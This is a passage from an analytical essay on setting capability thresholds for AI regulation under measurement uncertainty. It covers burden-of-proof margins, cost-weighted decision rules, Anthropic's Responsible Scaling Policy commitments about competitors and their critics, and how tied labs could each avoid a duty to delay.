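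To apply the second rule, the regulator needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest gap at which a model still counts as a match. Drug trials use such margins to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. With a margin of 5 points and an error rate of 5%, the regulator can show that a model is inside the margin if the whole 90% interval for the gap is below 5 points, and a lab can show that its model is outside if the whole interval is above 5.

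| Model | Score | Gap to A (90% interval) | Duty applies if the lab must prove its model is outside | Duty applies if the regulator must prove it is inside | Chance that the true gap is below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 169 | 1 (−2.5 to 4.5) | Yes | Yes | 97% |
| C | 166 | 4 (0.5 to 7.5) | Yes | No | 68% |
| D | 163 | 7 (3.5 to 10.5) | Yes | No | 17% |
| E | 160 | 10 (6.5 to 13.5) | No | No | 1% |

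The last column is based on a normal distribution for the true gap, centered on the measured gap. The true gaps are probably somewhat smaller than the table shows because of the winner's curse.

Which side bears the burden of proof changes the result for every model with a measured gap between 1.5 and 8.5 points. Four times as much testing would narrow that range to between 3.3 and 6.7 points.

The burden of proof also affects who wants more testing. If a model is truly equal to A, the regulator has a 76% chance of showing that it is inside the margin. With a quarter of the data, the chance falls to 32%. A lab that wants to avoid the duty therefore benefits from short, noisy tests if the regulator has to prove the match, but has a reason to pay for longer tests if the lab has to prove that its model is weaker.

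The regulator has to set the margin by deciding how much weaker a model must be before the danger is appreciably smaller. That depends on what models can do at each level of the index, so the regulator can't derive the margin from statistics.

### Missed risks and needless burdens

The costs of the two possible mistakes should determine who has to prove what. Let p be the chance that a model is inside the margin, M the harm from leaving out a model that belongs there, and N the cost of imposing the duty on one that doesn't. Applying the duty is better on average when

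p × M > (1 − p) × N, or p > N / (N + M).

If a missed model would cause $90 million of preventable harm on average and needless safeguards would cost $10 million, the duty should apply whenever p is above 10%, which in the table means B, C and D. If the costs were reversed, it should apply only to B. If they were equal, it should apply to B and C, for the same reason a buyer picks the model that is more likely to be better.

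The 5% error rate in the table implies that one kind of mistake is 19 times as bad as the other. Requiring the lab to prove that its model is outside the margin amounts to applying the duty whenever p is above 5%, which makes sense if missing a model is 19 times as bad as burdening one needlessly. Requiring the regulator to prove that the model is inside the margin makes sense if the needless burden is 19 times as bad.

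M is much harder to estimate than N. For a catastrophe, M is a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss, and experts may disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred. That disagreement can matter more than any improvement in the scores.

Different duties can also have different thresholds. Notifying a regulator takes little effort, so it makes sense even when p is low, while delaying a release for months requires stronger evidence. A companion to the benchmark study, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), similarly recommends reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that reach a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

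### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic's original policy did not depend on what its rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic separated the measures it plans to take whatever others do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the more ambitious set on its own. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

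Appendix A of version 3.4 lists three scenarios in which competitors' positions or safeguards give Anthropic an additional duty:

| Scenario | Evidence required | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
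| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

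"Highly capable" is an absolute threshold. A model reaches it, roughly, when it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI's contribution to research dramatically speeds up AI progress. The commitment for a company in the lead therefore depends on both this absolute condition and a relative one, the company's lead over others.

The appendix has no separate scenario for being level or behind. If a competitor has an equally capable model, Anthropic is not in the lead, so the commitment that depends on leading does not apply. The other two commitments depend on competitors' safeguards, so they can apply whether Anthropic is ahead, level or behind. But if Anthropic is level with two labs and only one has strong safety measures, the commitment to match those measures doesn't apply either, because the evidence has to cover every such competitor.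 Anthropic would still have to try to adopt any clearly better safeguard, and its plans that don't depend on competitors, such as protections against weapons misuse, would stay in place.

The wording also requires stronger evidence to start the duty to delay than to end it. The duty begins only once Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. Clear evidence may be hard to get, because labs don't publish everything they know about models still in training.

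A lead in time is also less certain than a lead in score. Suppose Anthropic's best model is 5 ± 3 points ahead on an index, and the leading scores rise by 15 points a year. The lead is then about four months, but the interval runs from about one and a half months to more than six. Appendix A doesn't define "soon" in months, so even an exact figure might not settle whether the duty applied.

Anthropic judges all of this itself. It says in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes judgment calls about what the policy means. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but does not focus on whether its decisions were right.

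### Reasons and objections

Anthropic changed its policy because of what it calls a collective action problem. If one lab paused to improve its safeguards while less careful labs went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The lab that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument is strongest when labs are close in capability. A lab that is far ahead can pause and stay ahead, which fits Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a significant lead.

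Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with a broader objection, questioning whether the AI industry should police itself at all. Karpf noted that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", citing its planned share sale and two profitable quarters. A company can be winning commercially without clear evidence that no rival will soon match its models. Karpf's objection has force even if Anthropic is right about collective action, because the company that would have to delay also decides whether it has a lead.

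The appendix sets a minimum, and Anthropic clarified in April that it could also pause in other circumstances. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. That reason applies whether or not Anthropic is first.

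Anthropic also sees a safety benefit in leading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can do more to get others to adopt good practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that the approach still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to mean that a lab can do the same from second or joint first place. If so, a lab has less reason to protect a narrow lead for the sake of safety.

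### When no lab is clearly ahead

Suppose two labs have highly capable models that are statistically tied, and each has promised to delay only if it is clearly in the lead. Neither can show that the other is behind, so neither has to delay. If they can't verify each other's safeguards, a promise to match strong competitors' safeguards doesn't apply either, so both models go ahead.

The problem gets worse with more labs, because the leader has to be clearly ahead of all of them. On the invented index, a lab that is truly 4 points ahead of its only rival has about a 60% chance of showing a significant lead. With two rivals that are each 4 points behind, its chance of showing a significant lead over both is about 43%.

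The wording of such promises suggests that this failure could happen, but the example is not based on a documented case. A real case could be hard to spot, since a lab that concludes it has no duty to delay may have nothing to announce.

Anthropic could reply that if one of two equal labs delayed, it would only give the other the lead. That is a reason not to delay alone, but it doesn't show that both labs should go ahead. A rule that applies to both avoids the problem. Under the EU's definition, tied models match each other, so a lab that is level with a rival still has its duties. A regulator could also apply a duty to every model in the possible-best set, or to every model whose developer can't show that it falls outside a margin. Either rule would cover more models when uncertainty is greater. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers have to make a case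 for the safety of their systems.

### A waiting period for much stronger models

Amodei's November essay outlines US legislation that would apply to all frontier labs. The legislation would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. Lifland (2026) supports the idea in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but would prefer a longer wait.

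A law along these lines would have to define "significantly greater" and specify the model to compare with. If it compared each new model with the same lab's earlier ones, a tie between labs would not exempt any of them from the wait. The law would also have to say which earlier model to use. Suppose the wait applies to gains of more than 5 points, and a lab improves its model by 3 points at a time. If each new model is compared with the one just before it, the lab can advance 12 points in four steps without waiting. If each is compared with the last model that completed a waiting period, the second step brings the gain to 6 points and the wait applies.

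Even then, the burden of proof could decide the outcome. Suppose the true gain is 6 points and the measurement error is the same as before. A regulator who had to prove that the gain was above 5 points would succeed only about 12% of the time. If the lab had to prove that the gain was below 5 points, the wait would apply about 98% of the time. Since a needless wait deprives a lab of at most about three months' use of one model in its research, there is a good case for putting the burden on the lab.

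Amodei would also let the government block a release or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. That condition is absolute, so applying it requires no ranking of models. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects disputed judgment calls, given the current state of risk assessment.

Lifland also estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period beginning in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates are very uncertain. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule would apply to every improvement, however small, so a law that exempted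 small gains would probably cause less delay.
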